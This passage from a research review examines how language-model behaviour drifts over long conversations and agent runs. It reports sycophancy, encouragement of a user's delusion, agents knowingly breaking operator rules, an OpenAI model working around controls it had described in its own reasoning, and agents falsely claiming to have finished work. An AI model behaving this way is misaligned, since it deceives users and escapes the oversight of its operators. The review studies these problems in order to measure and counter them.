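Earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite found that large numbers of examples can weaken trained refusals. In this test, however, Gemini refused more often as the number of harmful examples grew. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples, and that choice may have affected the result. If the rise in refusals is real, it does not fit the simple two-way formula, in which more examples of a behaviour can only make it more likely. A long run of reckless advice may also be evidence for a third possibility, that the prompt is an attempt at manipulation.

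### Whether the model is only continuing a pattern

Liu and colleagues tested whether the model was simply continuing the text in front of it, rather than becoming misaligned in any deeper sense, by presenting the same harmful answers as excerpts from documents. The rate of misaligned answers fell below 1%. It also stayed at or near zero when they labelled the harmful answers as negative examples or as reports about other people. When they asked Gemini to continue the style of harmful documents, 54% of its answers were misaligned, but the same request with safe documents of equal length produced none. The effect therefore needs both harmful content and a cue to treat it as behaviour to continue.

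After seeing eight pieces of bad financial advice, the model also gave bad advice about friendship. It was continuing a pattern in the context, but that pattern was broader than finance and closer to general recklessness. For a user who follows the advice, it makes little difference whether the cause is imitation or something deeper.

The size of the effect depends partly on how it is measured. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) object that published rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. They studied fine-tuned models, but Liu and colleagues' results support their point about questions. Gemini's rates rose to between 53% and 68% on a second set of questions designed to bring out undesirable traits. The choice of judge seems less important here, since human raters who did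 not know the conditions largely agreed with the scoring model.

Findings about fine-tuning may not carry over to examples in a prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Models instructed to adopt an evil persona showed no such trend. The paper did not test sets of examples in a prompt, whose effects could resemble those of either fine-tuning or instructions.

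### From example sets to ordinary interactions

Liu and colleagues made the setup more like an ordinary conversation by placing the harmful answers in the model's own earlier turns or in tool results. Unless asked to continue in the same way, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers 0% to 4.8% of the time. On the same questions, Gemini's rates were above 50% when a single prompt contained all the examples and left the next answer open, although the prompts also differed in other ways. When explicitly asked to continue, Gemini followed both kinds of history about equally, while Grok followed its own earlier turns far more than tool results. A model's earlier answers can therefore influence its later ones, but a few bad answers in the history rarely led to misaligned answers without a request to continue.

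These experiments used short, uniform sets of examples, whereas a long interaction contains good and bad answers on many subjects. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, examples of the old behaviour count as evidence against the new one. If a quarter of the examples in the invented calculation showed the old behaviour, the net evidence would halve and the switch would come after 256 examples instead of 64. Bigelow and colleagues did not test mixed sets, and none of these studies of misbehaviour used a conversation or an agent task of 100,000 tokens or more, so readers can't use their switch points and rates to predict whether or when a real conversation will drift.

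## How behaviour changes over long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers, and within days some posted conversations in which it had behaved strangely. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes Bing telling a married user that the couple did not love each other, and insisting to another that the year was still 2022.

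Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, linked such behaviour to sessions of 15 or more questions and offered two explanations. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. Another Microsoft post with the same title added that the context had to be cleared after each session to keep the model from getting confused.

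The cap reduced the amount of text, the number of turns and the user's opportunity to push the model in an odd direction all at once, so even if it worked, it could not show which of these had caused the trouble.

### Safeguards that weaken

OpenAI described a similar problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

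A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. By late September, OpenAI was testing a system that chose a model separately for each message, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT quoted by Willison (2025).

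OpenAI has since reported large improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training the model to notice risks that become clear only over several messages. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

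Anthropic published more detailed figures in late 2025. The first three columns of the table show how often its models responded appropriately to users who raised suicide or self-harm. The fourth shows how often they corrected course in conversations where an older Claude model might have been too agreeable. For the third and fourth columns, the model being tested continued a real conversation that an older Claude model had begun.

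| Model | Single high-risk message | Conversation of several turns | Taking over a troubled conversation | Correcting excessive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | – | – | 37% |

Opus 4.1 scores about the same as its successors on the single-message test but very differently on the longer tests. The drop from the first column to the second is harder to interpret because the longer test also checks more things, such as whether the model asks clarifying questions. The low scores in the last column may be partly because some conversations needed no correction, since Anthropic did not select them for bad replies.

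Anthropic also repeats some instructions during long conversations. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* mentions a "long_conversation_reminder" that the company may add to the end of a user's message to help the model remember its instructions.

### Why a model might drift

Reminding the model of its system prompt makes sense if the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. A 2,000-token system prompt makes up half of a 4,000-token context but 1% of a 200,000-token one. Its share of the attention also shrinks, because every added token takes some, unless the prompt's tokens score well above the others.

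In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied this effect in models whose system prompts gave them a character to play. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with another copy of itself. Li's group attributed the drift to "attention decay", a fall in the model's attention to the system prompt. Llama 2 is an old model with a window of only 4,096 tokens, so its rate of drift is a poor guide to current models.

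A model's own earlier replies can also make bad behaviour persist. Anthropic explains that a model treats the earlier replies in a conversation as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. This makes taking over a conversation that has already gone wrong a demanding test. When an early reply accepts a user's mistaken belief, the next reply can build on both the user's claim and the model's agreement.

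The model also adapts to the user, as Microsoft noticed with Bing's tone. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters the user too much. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally trace it to training on human ratings, which rewards agreement if raters prefer answers that agree with them. A long conversation gives the model more information about what the user would like to hear.

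### The Assistant Axis

A model can also drift when it has no system prompt at all. Developers train a model to answer as a helpful assistant, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in the model's internal vectors that shows how close it is to this default character. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction as follows:

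1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. Another model checked the answers, and the researchers discarded those that did not play the role.
3. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
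4. They did the same with 1,200 answers to the same questions in the model's default character.
5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the default vector. The result is the Assistant Axis.

A reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its average internal vector with the axis. A high value means that the model is close to its default character.

Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles' vectors varied most. In all three models, the first direction, along which they varied most, was similar to the Assistant Axis. It ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. In Gemma, the directions were nearly identical before and after assistant training, so the default character probably builds on human roles the model had already learned from ordinary text.

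Lu and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by adding a multiple of the axis to their internal vectors. A model pushed away from the Assistant end was less likely to identify itself as an AI. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. These effects show that the axis influences the default character rather than merely correlating with it.

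### Which conversations move the model

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, emotional support and philosophical discussion about AI. The models stayed near the Assistant end throughout the coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in the emotional and philosophical ones. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of the three simulated users they talked to.

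The conversations had the same maximum number of turns, so the number of turns alone cannot explain the difference. Fading attention to a system prompt cannot explain it either, because the models had no system prompt.

The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from one reply to the next. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near its default character. The model moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to reflect on its own nature or asked for writing in a particular voice.

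This makes it less likely that drift simply builds up with length. In one conversation, a user first told Qwen to act as a broker of illegal stock tips, which moved it far from the Assistant end. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the runs. Drift can therefore reverse as a conversation continues if the subject changes. However, the latest message also depends on what came before. For example, a user may ask a chatbot about its inner life only after the chatbot has encouraged the subject.

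A model's distance from the Assistant end only partly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful question in the next turn. The further its first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, but the correlations across their tests were moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the default character, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

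### Activation capping

To keep a model near its default character, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal vector of a token, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum allowed value of h · v. If τ is 5 and h · v is 2, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 7, the formula leaves h unchanged.

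The method applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The minimum that worked best was close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so the method also adjusts some replies that have not drifted.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that give a model a harmful role to get around its safeguards. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so this reduction still leaves many harmful answers. Capping did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing many options on these tests, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new ones.

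The 60% figure comes from prompts that attack the model directly, so it does not measure how well capping prevents gradual drift. The evidence for that is a few case studies. In one, a user became convinced that they had discovered a conscious AI and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but eventually told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, the model stayed measured and did not encourage the delusion. In conversations with isolated or suicidal users, the capped models suggested contact with other people where the uncapped ones had endorsed withdrawal.

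Replaying the same messages makes the comparison clear, but a real user would have reacted to the different replies. All the users were simulated or played by researchers, and none of the three models was a leading one or used written reasoning. Capping also requires access to a model's internal vectors, so only the developer can use it unless the model is open.

### When models talk to each other

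When two models talk with no person involved, nobody changes the subject or brings them back to a practical task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to short symbolic messages. Ko and Geiping cite this "spiritual bliss" state and mention one possible explanation, which is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies.

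Ko and Geiping looked for similar end states, which they call attractors, in debates of 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They paired seven models with one another and with copies of themselves. They used a separate program to turn each reply into a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average vector for the topic. Debates between copies of the same model started out alike but ended in regions of the vector space typical of that model.

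One of their measures of this separation is weaker than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between the end points of model A and those of the nearest other model, B, by the spread of A's own end points. Ko and Geiping treat a score above one as a sign of separation. But with W for the spread and μ for the centre of each set, their definitions give

score = 1 + (W(B) + ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖²) / W(A)

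which is above one even if the two sets overlap completely. Two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models in their table score less than that. (The eighth is Claude Opus 4.5, which only debated itself, for ten turns.) Their control experiments are more convincing. The models ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated debates with different random seeds, and the separation between models remained when both copies had a neutral role instead of arguing for or against.

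In debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little and drew other models towards its style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. How behaviour changes during a conversation therefore depends partly on which models take part.

### Beliefs that shift with talking and reading

Models can also change the opinions they express. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after giving them something to discuss or read. The discussions were debates and persuasion attempts about moral dilemmas and requests with safety implications. For the reading, the models were given political texts of up to 80,000 words and asked about subjects such as gun control. The researchers also measured behaviour, using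 tasks in which the choice of action or tool implied an opinion.

| Model | Stated belief after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated belief after reading | Behaviour after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 25.6% |
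| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% |

The percentages show how often a model's answer or action changed. GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7% when another model tried to persuade it with information. When models searched for material themselves instead of reading a given text, their stated beliefs changed less often, 1.7% of the time for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4.

Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so many of the cases were open to dispute. These figures therefore do not show that GPT-5 would change half of its opinions after every long conversation. It can also be reasonable for a model to change its answer after a good argument. The results from reading are more worrying, because nobody had asked the models to reconsider their views.

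Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from 2 to 10 rounds. Most of the shift in stated beliefs came early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who only asked the model for its opinions could therefore miss later changes in what it does.

### Sycophancy with real users

Most tests of sycophancy use a single message with no history. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini for two weeks, each in one continuous conversation. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens.

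Jain and colleagues then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on personal conflicts taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They counted a model as more sycophantic if it was less likely to indicate that the person asking had done something wrong. They compared answers without any history to answers with the full conversation, with a memory profile (a summary of key details about the user), and with an artificial conversation unrelated to the user.

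The memory profile had the largest effect in three models, increasing sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more sycophantic with the full conversation but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

In a separate test, the students rated how well two models' explanations of political topics reflected the students' own views. Ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only if the model could correctly infer the student's politics from the conversation. GPT-4.1 mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's were for 45%.

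### Tokens, turns and content

A long conversation usually has more tokens, more turns and more material that could influence the model than a short one, and many reports of drift do not separate the effects of these differences. The following experiments partly separate them.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What changed along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, reading | 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of political text | The amount of argument |
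| Geng and colleagues, persuasion | 2 to 10 rounds | Tokens and the number of arguments |
| Jain and colleagues, artificial conversation | Some history or none | Tokens and turns together, with nothing about the user |
| Jain and colleagues, memory profile | A short profile or no history | Mainly information about the user |
| Lu and colleagues, four subjects | The content of the conversation | Possibly the length of the messages |

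The evidence is strongest for content as a cause of changes in behaviour. Lu and colleagues saw very different drift over similar numbers of turns. A short profile also made Gemini 2.5 Pro much more sycophantic than an artificial conversation did (45% compared with 9%). The artificial conversation still had some effect, which was larger for Llama 4 Scout, at 15%. Any conversation in the context can therefore make a model more agreeable, although this test does not separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the number of turns.

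The best test of the effect of multiple turns is still the one by Laban and colleagues, who found that models did worse on the same task when users revealed it over several messages instead of all at once. They did not measure character or beliefs.

The evidence that the number of tokens alone changes behaviour is the weakest. In the reading experiment, longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, but with progressive texts most of the shift came early. If length alone were the cause, both kinds of text should have had a similar effect. A cleaner test would add neutral text to a conversation while keeping its turns and arguments the same.

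### When adapting is what the user wants

People expect a good assistant to do much of what these studies measure. Someone who has explained their job, their level of knowledge and their preferred style does not want to repeat this in every message. Jain and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts emails in the user's style, and acknowledge that deciding when a model reflects a user's perspective too much is a value judgement.

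Training a model to resist the user more can also make it push back more than users like. Anthropic attributes Haiku 4.5's better score at correcting excessive agreement to training that emphasised pushback. It reduced this pushback in Opus 4.5, which then corrected course less often. Correcting excessive agreement and avoiding excessive pushback may not completely conflict, since Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and that it improved in other areas too.

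Safety can also depend on a model changing its behaviour during a conversation. OpenAI's May 2026 changes train ChatGPT to answer an ordinary-looking request differently if the user showed signs of distress earlier.

A change in behaviour is justified when the conversation history gives a good reason for it. A user's profession, for example, is a good reason to explain a contract in more technical terms. Jain and colleagues found that models judged the same Reddit conflict more leniently after two weeks of unrelated chat, which is hard to defend as personalisation because the chat gave no reason for the leniency.

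## How agents keep to instructions over long runs

An agent gets few messages from people, so most of what enters its context comes from its own work. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a payment system and gives it a 200-token rule against touching customer records. The agent opens files, runs tests, reads error messages and writes notes on what to try next. If each step adds 2,500 tokens, the context grows from 10,000 tokens after four steps to a million after 400, and the rule's share of it falls from 2% to 0.02%.

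Like a system prompt in a long conversation, the rule shares the model's attention with more and more text as the run continues. After 400 steps, the context holds 400 examples of the agent's own behaviour and only one statement of the rule. If the software summarises the history to save space, the rule may disappear. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that violations then rose from 0% to 30%.

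### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock helped with only one of these goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails from investors and staff in favour of the other goal, but was never ordered to change.

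The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure. If an agent under no pressure puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal, but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Adding two sentences to the prompt, stating that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions, nearly eliminated the drift.

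The stronger prompt helped less when the goal changed during the run. In this version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a set condition, then return to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

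Arike and colleagues then tested two explanations for the drift. To see whether distance from the system prompt was enough to cause it, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case. To see whether agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these random replies.

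This favours pattern-following, but Arike and colleagues call the second test only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. In addition, an agent that copies nonsense makes no trades, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing the competing goal. The first test has a weakness too, since one repeated token is probably easier to ignore than the same amount of real text. Pattern-following would at least explain why agents with the stronger prompt resisted pressure so well when their goal stayed the same. All their earlier replies served that goal, so by copying them the agents kept pursuing it.

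### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models barely drift in the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with a more explicit prompt in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its transcript in their context. In a separate test, they rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, so a model that had been maximising profit now had to minimise emissions.

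| Model | Pressure alone | Taking over a drifting run | New goal in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted it |
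| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Almost no drift | Continued the drift | Adopted it |
| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Continued the drift | Kept to the old goal |

The last column is some of the best evidence for pattern-following. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3-235B both carried on as before, even though the old instruction was no longer in the context. Messages urging profit may have contributed, because the researchers always applied pressure against the current goal.

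Some of the inherited drift occurs because the new agent does not undo the previous agent's actions. In a harder takeover test with a planned change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell what GPT-4o mini had bought. Unclear instructions also contributed, since GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the goal applied to existing holdings.

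The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent had to order a hospital queue by insurance status while messages urged it to put the sickest patients first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, all except Qwen3-235B recovered. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue causes less confusion than managing a portfolio.

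### Instructions that conflict with a model's values

An agent is more likely to abandon a rule if its training favours the opposite. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 consecutive tasks in one codebase, with a rule in the system prompt. Some rules favoured security or privacy, while others required the agent to skip a security check for speed or write passwords into the code for convenience. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a warning from the legal department.

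GPT-5 mini at first followed the rule to skip the security check. When comments argued for security, it broke the rule more and more often. By the ninth task, it broke the rule in all ten runs. It rarely broke the opposite rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly with the rules on passwords and privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

A model that refuses to write passwords into code may be helping its user, but anyone who can edit the code can use a fake security warning to override the operator's instructions. The agent had also read more comments when the context was longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of length.

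### Whether prohibitions fade faster than requirements

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that agents stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Twelve models each read a policy file with eight formatting rules, then investigated a simulated software fault. Three rules required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed some of the rules in that report.

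| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No bullet points, with about 10,000 extra tokens of tool descriptions | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

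The decline is clear, but most of it comes from one rule. Gamage reports results for each rule from four models. Without the extra tool descriptions, Qwen 3.5's compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, while its compliance with the other four prohibitions stayed at 90% or above. Nemotron's results on bullet points went up and down, and Gemma 4 almost never broke any rule. Qwen 3.5 also failed to follow a requirement, ending its reply with the required tag less than half the time.

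Models habitually use bullet points in reports, so it may be more accurate to say that rules against strong habits fade. Gamage attributes the fading mainly to attention dilution as the context grows. If that were the main cause, the extra tool descriptions should have lowered compliance throughout, but after turn 5 they made no consistent difference to Mistral's use of bullet points. Another possible explanation is that each reply containing bullet points becomes an example for the next. The same process would help the model keep including a required incident number, since every correct reply repeats it. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from dilution.

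Gamage did not test a rule against revealing passwords, and such a rule may not fade at the same rate. The suggested remedy takes little effort. An operator can restate the prohibitions before the point where compliance usually drops below half, which was about seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and about ten for Mistral.

### Refusals that change in both directions

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests even when the context contains no rule against them. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents still refused when the context was full of other text. They took harmful tasks that require several tool calls, along with harmless versions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In most tests, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

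GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but it is unclear how far. The paper's summary gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section gives half the original rate. GPT-5 refused consistently at every length tested.

Neither change in refusal rate directly shows that a model became more or less safe. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it refused less at a length where it could no longer do the tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. Random tokens are also a poor imitation of an agent's history. Still, a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones.

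### Whether a full memory explains breakdowns

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on much longer runs. Each agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the agent could see only the latest 30,000, though it had tools for keeping notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. However, every model had runs that broke down.

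If full memory caused the breakdowns, agents should stop selling at around the time their memory fills. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | Day memory filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
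| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

Backlund and Petersson calculated a correlation of only 0.167 between when a model's memory filled and when it stopped selling, and concluded that memory limits do not explain the breakdowns. However, excluding just one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81. Even a high correlation would not prove that full memory was the cause, since an agent that uses fewer tokens per simulated day will tend to reach both points later. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory filled, which rules out a still-growing context as the immediate cause for them. It does not rule out the loss of older text, which begins when the memory is full.

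The transcripts are better evidence for the conclusion. Failures usually began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, then got an error when it tried to restock. The agent had misread a recent email rather than forgotten an old one, and it tried to solve an imaginary problem instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini started writing out a tool's name instead of calling it, and kept failing to call tools for about 1,300 messages. That looks like pattern-following, because every failed attempt gave the model another example to copy.

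In a comparison of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more of its history in context. The result may not apply to current models, because GPT-4o mini is a weak model and each setting was run five times.

The second version of the test simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but it was competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so that figure is hard to compare with the others. All four figures are far below the $63,000 that Andon Labs, which runs the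 test, estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It doesn't measure good conduct either. Opus 4.6 kept to its goal of making a profit so closely that it promised a customer a refund and saved money by not paying it.

### Agents that stop early

Some agents cut their work short because they expect to run out of context. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much of its context it had used. When it estimated that it was near the limit, it summarised its progress and rushed to finish, sometimes taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete. Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but too low, so it often did this with plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

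Cognition added reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt. It also switched on the model's million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, so the model never seemed close to the limit. Anthropic's documentation describes giving the model its token budget at the start and the remaining amount after each tool call. If the software summarises old context automatically, Anthropic advises developers to tell the model so and instruct it not to stop early.

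Agents also stop early for other reasons. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to collect a set number of distinct items from a code repository. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three out of nine 100-item tasks in each condition. Some failed by submitting duplicates or claiming to have finished when they had not. A separate program that counts valid items can catch both errors, regardless of how much context the agent estimates it has left.

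### Forgetting a rule and breaking it knowingly

An agent that breaks a rule late in a run may have lost track of it, or may still be able to state it. When Arike and colleagues asked agents for their goal at the end of the hardest test, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong one in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Menon and colleagues found that several of the models they tested identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it. In the coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues, a second model read the transcripts and judged that GPT-5 mini had explicitly planned its violations of the efficiency rule.

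Both problems appear in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), which describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training this ability produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". This evidence is valuable because it comes from a leading developer's own work, but OpenAI gives it one sentence and no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large either effect was.

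The model also broke limits on what it was allowed to do, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI attributes these breaches mainly to persistence. Earlier models gave up when blocked, whereas this one often kept looking for a way around the obstacle. In one case, the model's written reasoning described the control it was evading, so it had clearly not forgotten the control. In another, the user's instructions conflicted with those of a public project, and the model followed the project's.

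Restating a rule, or training a model to remember it, can help when the model forgets. If a model knows about a limit and works around it, the operator needs controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions and gave users a better view of long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a separately trained agent that watches the working agent and steers it back to its task when it drifts.

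Menon and colleagues warn that a model more resistant to drifting from its goal may also be harder to correct. In their results, Qwen3-235B resisted 30 steps of pressure to change its goal but also ignored a real change in its instructions.

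## What is lost when the context is summarised

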